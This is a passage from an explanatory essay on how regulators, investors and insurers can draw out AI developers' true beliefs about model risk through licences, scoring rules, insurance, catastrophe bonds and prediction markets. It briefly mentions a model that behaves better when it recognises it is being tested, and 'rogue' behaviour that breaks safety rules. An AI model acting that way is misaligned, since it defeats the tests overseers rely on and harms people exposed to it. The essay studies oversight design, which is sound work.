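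OpenAI's choice to accept $15 billion now and $35 billion later is weaker evidence of confidence in the milestone than the owner's choice in the first example, because OpenAI could also collect the later sum by listing its shares, which was largely its own decision. Suppose it thought a listing by the end of 2028 was 90% likely and independent of the milestone. It would then see a 91% chance of at least one trigger if it gave the milestone a 10% chance, and a 95% chance if it gave the milestone a 50% chance. A fivefold increase in its estimate for the milestone would therefore hardly have changed how it valued the deal.

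An investor could learn about a developer's beliefs by offering it a choice between a certain payment and a larger one that depends only on a milestone. For example, the investor could add to the price it pays for the developer's shares either a certain $2 billion, or $5 billion if an independent panel verifies a published list of abilities by the end of 2028. Leaving aside risk and the wait for the money, the developer would choose the $5 billion only if it thought the chance of meeting the milestone was above 40%. If the investor published the offer and the developer's choice, outsiders would learn something too. They would still have to allow for the developer's other reasons to look confident, because choosing the $5 billion would impress the next investor.

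## Licences that make a developer bet on its own test results

A regulator can offer a developer a similar bet, with access to the market as the prize. The developer pays a fee, and how much it may earn from its model depends on the results of later tests. A developer that expects its model to fail won't find the fee worth paying, so it stays out of the market without anyone having to prove that the model is unsafe.

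Suppose the fee is $10 million, and the developer gets a licence worth $200 million if its model passes all 300 independent tests. The regulator wants to keep out any model that fails at least 1% of the time.

| Model's failure rate | Chance of passing all 300 tests | Average value of entering | Average profit after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | $0.5 million | −$9.5 million |
| 1% | 4.9% | $9.8 million | −$0.2 million |
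| 0.5% | 22% | $44.5 million | $34.5 million |
| 0.1% | 74% | $148 million | $138 million |

A developer will pay the fee if its model fails 0.1% of the time, but not if it fails 1% of the time. The regulator pays nothing, and the developer can lose only the fee, which it has already paid, so limited liability is much less of a problem than it was for the multi-billion-dollar charges under the quadratic rule.

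The fee has to be at least the value of the licence multiplied by the chance that a model at the 1% limit passes. If release is worth $1 billion, as it is to the fictional developer, taking the test with a model that fails 1% of the time is worth an average of $49 million before the fee, so the developer would pay $10 million to try. To deter it, the regulator would have to raise the fee to about $50 million or require 459 clean tests instead of 300.

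### Useless drugs and profitable trials

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, developed this kind of licence with drug regulation in mind. In their example, a company can pay $10 million for a trial that 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones would pass. A company that knows its drug is useless loses $5 million on average by running the trial if approval brings a profit of $100 million, but gains $40 million on average if approval brings $1 billion. In the $1 billion case, if companies tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless.

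They also estimated a company's expected profit from seeking approval for a placebo under simplified versions of US drug rules, if trials cost $50 million. When approval requires success in two trials, the company loses $44 million on average if approval is worth $10 billion, but gains $13 million if it is worth $100 billion. When success in either of two trials is enough, the company gains $444 million on average if approval is worth $10 billion. These figures leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which make cheating less attractive.

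The remedy is to cap the applicant's profit, not counting the fee, at an amount that depends on the evidence. Bates and colleagues build the cap from an e-value, a number calculated from the test results that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the applicant's claim is false. In the example, where the developer claims that its model fails less than 1% of the time, the cap is 20 times the fee if all 300 tests succeed and 0 otherwise. For a model that fails 1% of the time, the cap averages 0.98 times the fee. A developer whose claim is false therefore can't expect to profit once the fee is counted. Bates and colleagues prove that every licence with this property has a cap equal to the fee times an e-value.

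They also show that these are the safest licences for a regulator that doesn't know how many applicants are bad. If almost all applicants are bad, any licence that bad applicants find profitable will do more harm than good.

A regulator using such licences doesn't need to know the size of the market. It can charge everyone $10 million and let each developer choose a cap.

| Cap on profit | Clean tests required | Average value if the model fails 1% of the time | Average value if it fails 0.1% of the time |
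|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 161 | $9.9 million | $43 million |
| $200 million | 300 | $9.8 million | $148 million |
| $1 billion | 459 | $9.9 million | $632 million |

The last two columns assume that the market is at least as large as the cap. A developer with a good model and a $200 million market takes the middle licence, because the smallest would limit its profit and the largest would add 159 tests without raising its profit. The developer could also propose its own licence, and the regulator would only have to check that a model at the 1% limit can't expect to earn back the fee.

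Capping the profit from a licence improves on Boutilier's compensation rule because the regulator doesn't have to estimate what release is worth. But enforcing the cap would require audits, as royalties do, and the cap doesn't remove the advantage of being first to market or of impressing investors. If passing the tests instead lets the developer sell as much as it can, the regulator still has to estimate the value of release.

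### The perfect market outcome

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies these licences to AI providers. In its scheme, the regulator sees only a model's outputs, not its code or training data. Each provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. The test results then determine the highest price the provider may charge for its service, up to a fixed limit.

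They call the result a perfect market outcome if every provider that meets the standard enters and every provider that breaks it stays out. This requires that no non-compliant provider can expect to recover its fee from any licence on the menu, and that each compliant provider can expect to profit from at least one.

Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists only for standards under which the non-compliant result patterns form a credal set, meaning one that is closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant. In a convex set, any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

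A checklist can easily break the second condition. Suppose each test ends in a safe result, a cyber failure or a biological failure, and a model is non-compliant if either kind of failure occurs at least 1% of the time. Model A has cyber failures 1.6% of the time and no biological ones, while model B has the reverse. A provider that tosses a coin to decide which model answers each request has a rate of 0.8% for each kind, so it meets the standard even though its users still face a total failure rate of 1.6%.

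A licence can't fix this, because its average value for the mixture is the average of its values for A and B. If a provider can't expect to recover the fee with either model alone, it can't with the mixture, and neither can an honest provider whose single model has the same 0.8% rates. The regulator could instead ban any model whose two failure rates add up to 1% or more. That would keep out A, B and the mixture, but also a model with 0.6% of each kind of failure, which met the original standard. A standard that sets a minimum for the worst-treated group of users often has the same problem, but a limit on one average, such as the overall failure rate, does not.

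However, the proof treats all the evidence as a single draw. In 10,000 separate tests, the provider that flips a coin for each request would have about 80 failures of each kind, whereas model A would have about 160 cyber failures. A regulator could therefore tell them apart and license only the mixture. Deciding whether to allow the mixture is harder, and the regulator should do so when it writes the standard.

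### Experiments with banned models

Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulation with three possible outcomes and three banned patterns. In each pattern, two outcomes had a 35% chance and the third had a 30% chance, with a different outcome at 30% each time. A provider mixed the three patterns equally, so each outcome occurred a third of the time. A regulator that compared the provider with each banned pattern separately gave it a valuable licence, but a regulator that also banned every mixture did not. The first regulator's test worked correctly, because the mixture wasn't on its list of banned patterns.

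They also trained two image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could do well by looking at the background. One classifier had ordinary training and relied on the background. The other was trained to do better on the group of pictures it handled worst. The fee was 15 units and the licence was capped at 250. After 300 pictures used to set up the comparison, the second classifier's licence grew to the full 250, while the ordinary one never earned back its fee. Almost all the difference came from pictures of water birds against land and land birds against water.

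This shows that the calculation works on real images, but the regulator had an easy task. It had defined the banned set as mixtures of the ordinary classifier and random guessing, so it already had a copy of the model it was trying to exclude, whereas a real regulator would face models it had never seen.

In a simulated fairness test, the standard required the rates of favourable decisions for two groups to differ by less than 60 percentage points. Providers entered only when their gap was about 45 points or less, so some that met the standard stayed out. The licence measured the gap by comparing pairs of individual decisions, which overstates it. At the rates used in the simulation, a true gap of 50 points appears as 58, so the provider has little to gain from betting that it is below 60.

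Singh and colleagues also warn that making providers prove their compliance may raise the cost of entry and favour large companies. Scaling the fee to the size of the licence would help. A small developer could pay $250,000 for a $5 million licence and face the same 300 tests, if somebody else paid to run them.

### Retesting and early release

If a developer whose model fails 1% of the time can take the 300 tests ten times for one fee, its chance of passing at least once rises from 4.9% to about 40%, and entry is worth $79 million. Charging $10 million for each attempt restores the deterrent, because the developer then loses a little money on each attempt on average. The regulator has to count testing a slightly altered model as a new attempt. It also has to use new tests each time, because otherwise the developer could train the model on the old ones.

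A developer may also want to keep testing and stop when its results look best. According to *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026), if the reward comes at the end, bad applicants can't profit from this if and only if the licence divided by the fee is an e-process. An e-process is a running score that averages at most 1 for a bad model, whatever stopping rule the applicant uses.

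One such licence starts at $10 million, grows by about 1% with each success and falls to zero at the first failure. It reaches $204 million after 300 successes, so it is almost the same as the licence in the first example. A gentler version grows by about 0.5% with each success and halves with each failure. A good developer can survive some bad luck under this version, but needs about 600 successes in a row to reach the same value.

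If the developer starts selling before the tests end, the regulator can't take back what it has already earned. Chugg and colleagues suggest milestones for this case. A non-compliant model has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching a score of 10, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. The regulator could therefore allow $50 million of profit at a score of 10 and another $500 million at 100, because

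$50 million ÷ 10 + $500 million ÷ 100 = $10 million,

which is the fee. Under the stricter of the two licences above, a model without any failures would reach these milestones after 230 and 459 tests. This would suit a gradual release, with more users allowed as the evidence improves.

### When the tests differ from real use

The fee deters only developers that expect to fail the tests. A model that fails 0.1% of the tests but 2% of real requests still passes overall 74% of the time. A model could have this gap if it behaves better when it recognises a test.

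The tests also have to be independent. If the 300 tests are really 30 problems in ten versions each, and a model passes or fails all ten versions of a problem together, a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests instead of 4.9%. Its developer would then expect $148 million in return for a $10 million fee.

Rare failures require many more tests. With the same fee and licence, keeping out models that fail once in a million uses would take about 3 million clean tests. The fictional developer's regulator is worried about a single cyberattack within a year, which it can't repeat 300 times. It would have to test for something related, such as how often the model helps with an attack when asked.

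### What a developer reveals by paying

So far we have assumed that the developer knows its model's failure rate. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies seldom know how well their drugs work. AI developers are often unsure about their models too. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its model fails 1% of the time and a 10% chance that it fails 0.1% of the time. Entering is worth $23.6 million on average, so the developer pays the $10 million fee even though it thinks the model is probably non-compliant. If many developers were in this position, about 37% of the models that passed would fail 1% of the time.

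A developer needs more confidence to accept a higher fee. At $79 million, this developer would enter only if it thought the lower failure rate was more likely than the higher one. The regulator can learn more about a developer's confidence by offering a choice of licences. Suppose it still requires 300 clean tests but offers a $100 million licence for $20 million or a $300 million licence for $120 million. A developer with a large enough market stays out if it puts the chance of the lower failure rate below about 22%, takes the smaller licence between 22% and 65%, and takes the larger one above 65%.

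*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) develops menus of this kind, in which the fee, the reward and the strictness of the test all vary with the applicant's reported probability that its proposal is good. With enough options, the applicant's choice can reveal the probability it actually believes. But both sides have to know beforehand how good and bad proposals would perform in the test, which is hard for a new kind of AI model.

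It is harder to get a developer to state its model's exact failure rate. Every developer whose model fails less than 1% of the time expects to gain more from the strict growing licence than from the gentler one, whether the failure rate is 0.9% or 0.01%. Ramdas (2026) finds a similar problem in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*. Under standard licences that let applicants state how good their product is, all the good applicants gain by exaggerating.

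Ramdas designs licences that keep out bad applicants and under which applicants do best by reporting the true average. For results between 0 and 1, such as 0 for failure and 1 for success, the design uses pairs of independent tests. It uses one result in each pair to keep out bad applicants and the other to help score the report. The design assumes that applicants care only about average profit and can't tamper with the data.

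In this design, a developer does best by reporting honestly, but it gains very little by doing so. With a $10 million fee and a 1% limit, a developer whose model fails 0.5% of the time but claims 0.1% loses at most about 10 cents on one pair of tests. Over 150 pairs, it loses about $32 on a licence worth roughly $21 million on average. Almost any outside benefit from claiming a lower failure rate would be worth more than that, so the regulator should give the developer's decision to pay the fee much more weight than the failure rate it states.

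## Insurance fees and bonds for catastrophes

A regulator can run 300 tests to catch a model that fails 1% of the time. It can't use repeated trials to measure the chance of a disaster, so it has to ask the developer how likely one is. But payments give the developer very little incentive to answer honestly when every plausible answer is close to zero.

### Why small probabilities are hard to score

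Suppose a developer with no other stake believes a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening within a year, but states 1%. Under a quadratic rule scaled to $1 billion, the misstatement costs it $81,000 on average ($1 billion × 0.009²). A developer that believes 1% and states 0.1% loses the same amount. If the disaster would do $100 billion of direct damage, the two forecasts differ by $900 million in expected harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) warns that a catastrophe of that size could, in the worst case, erase several trillion dollars of economic output.

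The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, is more sensitive to small probabilities. It charges a forecaster that states *r*

$1 billion × −ln(*r*) if the event happens, and $1 billion × −ln(1 − *r*) if it does not,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Rule and outcome | Developer states 0.1% | Developer states 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic payment, disaster | $2.0 million | $19.9 million |
| Quadratic payment, no disaster | $999,999,000 | $999,900,000 |
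| Logarithmic charge, disaster | $6.9 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Logarithmic charge, no disaster | $1.0 million | $10.1 million |

Under this rule, the developer that believes the probability of disaster is 0.1% loses about $6.7 million on average by stating 1% instead. But if it states 0.1% and the disaster happens, it owes about $6.9 billion, roughly 1,000 times as much. Reducing the scale of the payments makes the charge affordable but shrinks the reward for honesty in the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change.

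A regulator also can't rely on the developer's record, because ruling out a 1% risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 comparable forecasts without a disaster. A company that releases four major models a year, with one forecast for each, would need 75 years to make that many.

### When nobody can pay or collect

Limited liability weakens the logarithmic rule where it is most useful. A developer that can pay at most $3 billion would pay that amount after a disaster whether it had forecast a 4% chance or a one-in-a-billion chance. A lower forecast still saves it money if nothing happens, so it does best by forecasting zero whenever it believes the chance is below about 13%. If the disaster would bankrupt the company anyway, the charge would not affect its owners.

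Trout (2025) concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, but that many AI start-ups probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, which has raised much more money since then. A company that can pay $20 billion may still be unable to pay for a $100 billion disaster.

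To his own surprise, Trout also concludes that bankruptcy is not the main reason AI companies take too little care. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on the race for market share, overconfident founders and safety research that benefits rivals as much as the company that pays for it. Overconfidence also affects forecasts, because a scoring rule can only encourage founders to report what they believe. A founder who sincerely believes the risk is 0.1% will forecast 0.1%, even if the evidence supports 1%.

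In the worst disasters, a forecaster may not survive to be paid. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raises this problem in discussing a contest where skilled generalist forecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and experts on the risks put it at about 6%. A forecaster who is paid only if humanity survives has a reason to put the chance of extinction at zero. This incentive could have lowered both groups' forecasts, but it doesn't by itself explain the gap between them. For long-run questions, the organisers compared forecasts with other people's forecasts instead of waiting for the outcome.

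### Charging for the risk in advance

A regulator can also collect the money before anything goes wrong. Trout has argued that the government should act as insurer of last resort for AI disasters that private insurers can't cover, and charge developers according to the risk. Under his 2024 plan, developers would have to join, and the government would pay for the harm they caused. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so the fee for that risk would work purely as a tax.

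Suppose the harmful event would cost other people $10 billion, and the fictional developer must pay a fee equal to the expected harm. The fee is $3 billion if the estimated chance is 30%, and $1 billion if it is 10%. Since release is worth $1 billion, the developer would release the model only if the estimate was below 10%, even without a release limit. It would also have a reason to make the model safer, since cutting the risk from 9% to 4% would lower its fee by $500 million.

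The government then has to estimate the risk. If the developer persuades it to lower the estimate from 30% to 5%, the developer pays $500 million for a release worth $1 billion. Under Trout's plan, the government would survey experts, including developers, and pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. It would spend part of the fees on safety research, adding public money to projects that developers chose to support.

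### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec, who introduced the Bayesian Truth Serum in 2004, designed it for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each possible answer. The score for an answer is

ln(share of respondents who gave it ÷ share they predicted),

where the predicted share is a kind of average of everyone's predictions (the geometric mean). A respondent also earns a second score for predicting the shares accurately.

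Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that 40% of experts will be worried if it is dangerous and 10% if it is safe. A worried expert takes their own worry as a sign that others are worried too, and predicts that 34% will be. An expert who isn't worried predicts 22%. With many honest respondents, the answers score as follows.

| Answer | Score if dangerous | Score if safe | Average expected by a worried expert | Average expected by an unworried expert |
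|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Worried" | 0.42 | −0.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| "Not worried" | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.02 |

Each expert expects to earn more by answering honestly. Worried experts think the others underestimate how common worry is, so they expect their own answer to be surprisingly common. The method suits Trout's plan better than a payment based on the outcome because the government can pay the experts as soon as the survey closes, whether or not a disaster happens or anyone survives it. But it rewards sincere opinions even when they are wrong, so a mistake shared by most experts would also distort the fee.

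The method also works poorly when only the developer knows about a problem. A developer that knows it is the only respondent to have seen a failed test has no reason to expect worry to be more common than the others predict, so it has no reason to expect a good score for admitting that it is worried.

Developers also have a stake in the answers. If the government averages 50 estimates, a developer that states 5% instead of 30% lowers the average by half a percentage point, which cuts the fee in the example by $50 million. The government could exclude each developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee. Developers would then affect only their rivals' fees, but they could still exaggerate rivals' risks to hurt them or agree to understate one another's risks.

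Respondents would lose very little by agreeing on a false answer. In the standard version of the method, all the scores add up to zero, so the group's total is the same whatever its members say. Suppose all 50 respondents agree to say "not worried" and to predict that 2% will say "worried". If one of them admits to being worried, exactly 2% have given that answer, as predicted, so it scores zero. The agreed answer would have scored 0.02. Using independent experts would make such an agreement harder to organise, but they know less about unreleased models.

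The Truth Serum was Trout's best guess at the time, and he looked for a specialist to test it. He has not explicitly abandoned it, but in 2025 he wrote that "considerable work remains" before methods such as prediction markets could help the government set premiums. In a later call for researchers (MATS's *Cristian Trout*), he calls forecasting these losses "the critical challenge" for a government insurance scheme covering disasters that cost more than about $10 billion. He expects the solution to involve modified prediction markets and peer prediction, the family of methods that includes the Truth Serum.

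### What private insurers can reveal

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so its price is some evidence of how large it thinks the risk is. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI liability for a premium of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. At that rate, a premium of 8% would imply expected claims of roughly 3% to 5% of the maximum payout. The insurers' actual estimate could be lower, because they charge extra for risks they don't understand.

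A developer's choice between insurance contracts could reveal something about how likely it thinks a disaster is. Suppose an insurer charges $160 million to cover all losses up to $2 billion, or $60 million if the developer pays the first $1 billion of any loss. If any disaster would cost at least $1 billion, a developer that cares only about its average financial result takes the cheaper contract when it believes the chance of a disaster is below 10%. A cautious developer might buy full cover even if it believed the chance was lower than that. A developer that a disaster would bankrupt anyway might take the cheaper contract even if it believed the chance was much higher, unless it had to set aside the $1 billion beforehand.

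Trout wants the law to require a few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. A developer couldn't buy it from an insurer that it alone owned, because that insurer would have little reason to challenge its parent. He would prefer a mutual, which the developers would own together. If five developers shared its losses equally, a $2 billion claim against one would cost each of the others $400 million, so each would have a reason to check the others' claims about safety. Others would still bear the cost of damage above the limit. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this kind of insurance.

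### Bonds that lose their value after an AI incident

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors to cover a disaster. An insurer sells the bonds and keeps the proceeds in a separate account, typically for three to five years. If a specified event happens, such as a hurricane above a certain strength, the money helps pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back with interest. Trout and colleagues include these bonds among the arrangements that could cover the worst AI risks.

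One detailed proposal is for AI developers to issue similar bonds against "rogue" behaviour, meaning that a system departs from its stated goals or safety rules and causes harm. Each developer would define the event that triggers its own bond, including the exact threshold. In the proposal's economic model, investors lose everything they put in if the event happens, and the money goes to the victims. Because investors provide the money in advance, victims can be paid up to the size of the bond even if the developer is bankrupt.

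The interest rate would show what investors think of the risk. If a safe investment returns 4% a year and investors care only about their average return, a one-year bond must pay

1.04 ÷ (1 − chance of the trigger) − 1.

The proposal's model assumes that investors are risk-averse, so they demand more than risk-neutral investors would. The last column of the table uses the model's formula with risk aversion set to 1.

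| Investors' estimate of the chance | Interest rate if they care only about the average | Interest rate if they are cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 26.7% |
| 30% | 48.6% | 157% |

On a $1 billion bond, the difference between a 0.1% and a 1% risk is worth at least $9 million a year, far more than the $81,000 under the quadratic rule. But an outsider who didn't know how cautious the investors were could interpret an interest rate of 5.9% as a risk of 1.8% instead of 1%. Investors this cautious wouldn't buy the bond at any interest rate if they thought the risk was above about 35%.

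The rate also reflects the investors' belief, not the developer's. The proposal expects investors to rely on independent auditors, who would judge how well a developer manages its risks but could not predict rogue behaviour. A failed test that the developer hid from the auditors would not affect the rate. Issuing more bonds than required might reveal some private worry, since a developer that thought the rate too high for the true risk would issue as few as possible.

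Letting the developer write the trigger is the weakest part of the design. Investors gain from a narrow trigger because they are less likely to lose their money, and the proposal's own model implies that they would accept a lower rate. This contradicts the proposal's claim that investors would demand higher interest if a trigger were too narrow or too lenient. A bond that paid out only if an AI system destroyed a power station would cost the developer very little and be nearly useless to victims. Investors might charge more for vague wording, but a regulator that wanted useful cover would have to write or approve the triggers itself.

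Selling the bond could make a developer less careful, because the investors' money would pay for damages the developer might otherwise owe. If the developer releases a riskier model after selling a three-year bond, it pays no extra interest until it has to sell another. The interest rate also cannot reflect the risk of extinction, because investors who die in the disaster would lose a safe investment too, so they have no reason to ask for more interest.

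### Charging for near misses

A regulator could instead base payments on smaller events that occur more often. If near misses are 20 times as likely as disasters, the developer that reports a 0.1% chance of disaster as 1% must also report a 2% chance of a near miss as 20%. Under the quadratic rule, the lie then costs the developer 400 times as much on average, or $32.4 million.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages for cases in which an AI system causes a smaller harm but could plausibly have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. As under strict liability, developers would pay for results, but they would pay before a catastrophe because nobody could collect the money afterward. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. If the model causes two near misses a year on average, a court could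 charge $500 million for each, which the largest companies can pay.

The court wouldn't need to ask the developer for a forecast, and a developer that knew its model was dangerous would expect to pay more. But the court would have to know that one disaster occurs for every 2,000 near misses. If the true rate is one for every 200, the charge should be $5 billion. Developers could also reduce the charge by preventing near misses without making a disaster any less likely.

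They could hide near misses too. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, works out how large a penalty for lying has to be in a related case. The operator of an AI agent declares which model it uses, and a less reliable model costs more to insure. The insurer later compares the agent's behaviour with what it would expect from the declared model. Chen proves that declaring the true model is always at least as good as lying if and only if, for every profitable lie,

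penalty ≥ gain from the lie ÷ chance of detection.

The result holds only if every profitable lie has some chance of being detected, because no finite penalty can deter a lie that can't be. For example, a developer that saves $500 million by hiding one of the near misses described above, and has a 10% chance of being caught, must face a penalty of at least $5 billion. A developer that believes the risk of a disaster is 1% but forecasts 0.1% is even harder to punish, because a year without a disaster is almost as likely under either figure. The regulator would need internal documents or a witness to prove the lie.

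Chen also shows how a low count of harmful actions can mislead an insurer. One model, Kimi-K2.5, often produced commands in an invalid format, so they never ran and the insurer never charged for them. This happened in all six runs of a pilot and about 36% of the time in a larger experiment. In a worked example based on the pilot, an operator that paid nothing for failed commands did better with this model than with one that worked. Charging for each failure reversed the result. A regulator that rewards few near misses should check whether the model was doing useful work.

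Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory reporting of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. Charging companies heavily for each near miss would make them less willing to contribute to the database. The regulator may have to choose between using near misses as evidence and charging for them, or else charge much less for incidents that a company reports itself.

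### Whether small incidents predict large ones

How well near-miss payments work depends on how well small harms predict large ones. Suppose ten AI incidents a year cost more than $10 million each, and the number of incidents above a given cost is inversely proportional to a fixed power of that cost. If the power is 1, an incident costing more than $10 billion happens once a century on average. If it is 0.8, one happens every 25 years, and if it is 1.2, every 400 years. Even after ten years and 100 incidents, an estimate of 1 for the power would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the regulator couldn't rule out 25 years or 400.

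Ten years of data would also cover very different systems. Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. They also say that reliability is improving more slowly than capability and that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. More than 80% of deployments depend on three providers, so a fault in one model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. A record of separate small failures would be little help in estimating that risk.

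Some disasters may happen without smaller ones first. A model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, for example, might not cause any minor outbreaks beforehand. Insurers have also failed to foresee some past disasters. Trout finds that they have priced recognised risks fairly well, even when the size of the losses was uncertain, as with nuclear accidents and large cyberattacks. But the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic surprised them because they had not seriously considered such events.

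AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes asking insurers to estimate the losses from specified AI disasters, as the US government does for terrorist attacks. This would make insurers think about events that have never happened, and their estimates could help a regulator decide how large a bond or insurance policy should be. But the exercise doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is, and an insurer that only answers a survey doesn't lose money if its answer is wrong.

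## Prediction markets for employees and other insiders

Traders in a prediction market lose money when they are wrong. The simplest contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on a harmful event trades at 10 cents, and an engineer at an AI developer knows about a failed test and believes the chance is 30%. Each contract costs her 10 cents and is worth 30 cents to her on average, so she buys. Her purchases push up the price until it reaches 30 cents or she has spent all she is willing to risk. Outsiders can then read the price as a rough probability without knowing who bought or why.

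The engineer has much less at stake than the company, so she may reveal what it wouldn't. Suppose she owns 0.001% of the company, so her share of a release worth $1 billion is $10,000. If she buys 50,000 contracts at an average of 20 cents, she expects a profit of $5,000. Trading leaves her worse off only if her purchases have more than a 50% chance of stopping the release. A founder who owns 10% has $100 million at stake and would keep quiet.

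### Markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries

Some companies have run markets for their own staff, partly to hear bad news that employees are afraid to tell their managers. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied three of the largest. Google asked mainly about its quarterly goals, such as finishing a product on time; Ford about car sales and new features; and Koch Industries about commodity prices, the economy and politics. The published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), calls Koch Industries "Firm X".

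| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes a quarter | Raffle for a few $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
| Average squared error, compared with experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% to 9% lower |

Ford's market faced the strongest competition, because the company has long employed experts to forecast sales. But the comparison covers only 78 forecasts, and a difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. The results at Google and Koch are statistically much stronger, but the "experts" there only chose the ranges or thresholds for the contracts, and may have put less effort into that choice.

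Google's markets were too optimistic, especially about whether teams would finish projects on time. The estimates imply that a contract priced at 50 cents on a project meeting its deadline paid only about 25 cents on average. Markets on outside events were not too optimistic, and at Google the optimism had faded by the end of the period as experienced traders bet against it.

People working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades. Both groups leaned towards good outcomes, but only the friends did so by a statistically significant amount. Neither group reliably made or lost money. Software engineers in general bet against overpriced contracts and earned higher returns.

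Some of the optimism may have been an attempt to impress managers, but some was probably sincere. When Google's share price rose 2%, prices for good outcomes were three or four cents higher, but the effect soon vanished. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also didn't know how anyone's pay depended on a project, only who worked on it. Still, an AI developer's staff may have bonuses or shares whose value depends on a launch, and prizes like Google's, worth $25 to $100 per active trader, wouldn't outweigh them. A company that wants honest forecasts should invite people to trade who know the model but gain little from its release.

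Prediction markets also help only if managers want to know the forecasts. At one meeting, a Google executive said that the company had failed for six quarters to fill a senior post and that the market had forecast this. Google then changed its plans and met the goal that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases at other companies in which senior managers closed or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, because the prices would have given its staff inside information. An AI developer would have similar reasons not to run markets on its models' most dangerous capabilities.

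### Paying for markets in AI capabilities

Public markets can run without a manager's permission, but few people trade contracts on the details of AI progress. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, 2026) calls for AI companies, other large technology firms and philanthropists to pay for such markets. Some contracts would cover capabilities, such as scores on ARC-AGI-3, and others would cover employment and wages in particular occupations, using official US statistics.

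A sponsor could offer to take either side of each bet, but might lose a lot of money. Fradkin and colleagues prefer that the sponsor pay traders who post offers close to the current price, so that others can buy and sell cheaply. These traders would still risk their own money. Nobody knows how large the subsidy would have to be.

Long-term contracts need more support because they tie up traders' money. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening within five years and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. If the market pays no interest, the trader will offer at most 49 cents for a contract that pays $1 at the end of the five years if the event has happened, so the price understates the probability.

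Fradkin and colleagues set four tests for a good contract: anyone can check the result, the measure won't change, no trader can easily move it, and enough people care about it to trade. A contract on employment in a large occupation does well on the first three, but a contract on one developer's next model does worse because the developer can change the test settings or the release date. Fradkin and colleagues also reject contracts on whether AI "caused" something, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

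### Inspecting the developer's records

A regulator could examine what a developer knows instead of asking it for a forecast. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that a public agency or its contractor run several AI forecasting systems, which he calls evaluators. They would read every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes, and estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one to twelve months. A high enough estimate would trigger a pause in development, which would end once the estimated risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

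Abaluck would combine this with prediction markets. Developers could give employees money that they must use to trade on internal markets, so that there is always someone to trade with. The evaluators would also consider public market prices. Giving employees money would get more of them to trade, but those holding contracts that pay out if security fails would gain from a failure, so the company would have to limit those holdings.

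The developer no longer gains by stating a false number, but it does gain by hiding records. Abaluck therefore wants regular audits, as well as penalties for wilful concealment that seriously weakens oversight. The penalties would include large fines, criminal liability, and suspending or revoking permission to train or release models. Under the rule for insurance penalties described earlier, if a developer hides a failed test to get a release worth $1 billion, and has a 10% chance of being caught, it must stand to lose $10 billion. Losing its licence might cost a successful company that much, even if it couldn't pay such a fine.

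Nobody has yet shown that the evaluators would forecast well enough. Abaluck estimates that the best language models now match the median member of the public but remain worse than "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. This comparison is indirect. People answered only a set of questions from July 2024, so he uses two older models to link their scores to those of newer models on later questions.

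He sets out three things to establish before anyone relies on the evaluators:

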